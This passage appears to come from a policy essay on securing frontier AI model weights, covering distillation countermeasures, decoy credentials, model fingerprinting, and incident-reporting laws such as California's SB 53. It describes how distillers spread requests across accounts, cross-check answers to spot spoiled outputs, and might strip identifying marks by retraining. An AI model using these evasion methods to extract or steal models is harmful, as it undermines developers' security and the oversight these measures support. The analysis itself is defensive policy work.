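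According to Nevo in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars. SL5 is meant to withstand an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion, so the defender would have to spend at least ten times as much as the attacker. That could be reasonable for a model that automates AI research, but hard to justify for one like Mythos Preview, which an open-weight model matched within seven months. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that security is cheaper to build into a data centre than to add later, so companies have to decide early whether to build to SL5.

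### Making distillation less useful

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that American developers detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they learn with one another.

Developers can look for signs of distillation, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance or subscriptions that produce as much traffic as a large company. This works until the distiller spreads the requests over more accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent about 850 requests a day from each account. With ten times as many accounts, it would have sent about 85 from each, as many as a busy programmer might send. Detection makes distillation harder but doesn't stop it, and stricter thresholds inconvenience more of the honest customers.

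Altered answers are meant to spoil the training data. A developer might leave out a reasoning step or give a slightly worse solution, and a student model trained on many such answers would learn the mistakes. The danger is that honest users could get altered answers too. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 heavy users are distillers, and the developer's test catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of honest users. The developer would then alter answers for 900 distillers and 990 honest customers. A customer who is refused at least knows that something is wrong, but a hospital's engineer who received a subtly worse security fix might install it.

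Distillers can also notice spoiled answers more easily than ordinary customers can. The agencies say distillers already check the quality of answers for signs of countermeasures and switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks one. They can also send the same problem from two accounts and compare the results, which an honest user with one account has no reason to do. Some of the spoiled answers would also go to people who thought they were using a Chinese model, because Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' requests to Claude.

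A developer can therefore justify altering answers only when the evidence against an account is very strong. If the test wrongly flagged one honest user in 10,000, it would affect about ten customers in the example. When the evidence is weaker, the developer can slow the account down, ask for identification or hide more of the reasoning, all of which the customer can see and challenge.

Sharing information is the least harmful of the agencies' recommendations. A campaign that sends a modest amount of traffic to each of four developers may be obvious once the developers compare network addresses and payment details. Customers lose some privacy, and companies may fear breaking competition law. Sharing also can't stop a developer like Moonshot from training a model to hack without copying anyone else's model.

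### Decoys, marks and shared warnings

A decoy credential is a realistic password or API key that nobody has any reason to use. The developer leaves it in code or on a server, and any attempt to use it sets off an alarm. Decoys cost almost nothing and cause few false alarms. If 10% of the keys in a system are decoys, a thief who tries 20 at random has an 88% chance of hitting at least one, while a careful spy who tries only one has a 10% chance. Decoys work well against gangs that collect keys in bulk, but poorly against an insider who knows which keys are real.

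A decoy file can help trace an intruder as well as raise an alarm. In 1987 the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who was tracking an intruder through the computers of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, planted invented documents about missile defence. The intruder, who was selling material to the KGB, spent so long copying them that engineers could trace the call to West Germany. A developer could similarly place a worthless file of the right size and name near its model weights.

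Developers can mark a model, for example by training it to give set answers to a few secret prompts, to help identify it after a theft. If an unrelated model had an independent one in a thousand chance of matching each of five answers, its chance of matching all five would be one in 10¹⁵. Using different prompts for the copies at Amazon, Google and Microsoft would also show which copy a thief took, but the developer would then have several slightly different models to test. A thief might also remove the mark by training the model further. A more important limitation is that the developer has to be able to send prompts to the stolen model. An intelligence service that runs it in a sealed building will never allow that, so marks are useful mainly against people who resell or publish the model.

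Sharing warnings helps companies find what they have missed, as OpenAI's July disclosure did for Anthropic. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among all AI security measures. Banks and power companies already have membership bodies that pass on warnings without naming the victim. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, does some of this for AI, though only some developers take part. But a central store of incident reports would itself be worth stealing.

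### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But the law counts unauthorised access to weights or theft of them as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If an intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly for spying, the theft would usually not meet that condition. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it doesn't cover strong models trained with less computing.

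The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers theft more directly. Companies that sign it promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their most capable models, including theft of weights, within five days of learning of them. Signing is voluntary, and the reports go to the EU's AI Office, not to the public. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline and was due to take effect in January 2027.

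The California law and the EU code also rely on safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but violations are hard to detect when the framework contains few precise commitments.

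Reporting rules take up some of developers' staff time and cause them some embarrassment. The rules also all miss thefts that the company hasn't noticed.

### How much more silence could tell a planner

In the earlier Bayesian example, hearing nothing lowered a planner's estimate that a foreign service had access from 20% to 15%. Better detection would make it more likely that somebody notices the access, and a duty to report would make whoever notices less likely to keep it secret.

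| Change | Chance that somebody notices | Chance that they keep it secret | Chance that the public hears nothing | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 70% | 15% |
| Reporting duty | 50% | 10% | 55% | 12% |
| Better detection | 80% | 40% | 52% | 12% |
| Both | 80% | 10% | 28% | 7% |

Better detection and a reporting duty together do more than the sum of their separate effects, because reporting rules apply to more cases when companies notice more. A developer might have only a 10% chance of noticing a very careful thief of weights. In that case, the absence of a public report lowers the estimated probability of theft from 20% to about 19%, with or without a reporting duty. If the chance of noticing rises to 40%, the estimate falls to 16%, or to 14% with the duty added. For stolen weights, developers and governments should therefore improve detection first.

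The table also assumes that reports become public. Under SB 53, California will publish anonymized yearly summaries starting in 2027, but a year with no reported incidents would reveal little about quiet thefts, because the law's definition of an incident excludes most of them. Planners would learn more if California counted every theft of weights, harmful or not, and if the AI Office regularly published the number of breaches companies reported to it, which both could do without naming companies.

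Measures that prevent access lower the starting estimate instead. If hardware keys and shorter contractor access cut it from 20% to 10%, the absence of reported leaks would lower it further, to about 7%, the same result as better detection and a reporting duty combined. But a hospital or bank can use the lower starting estimate only if it knows the measures are in place, so developers would have to publish them and let outside auditors check them.
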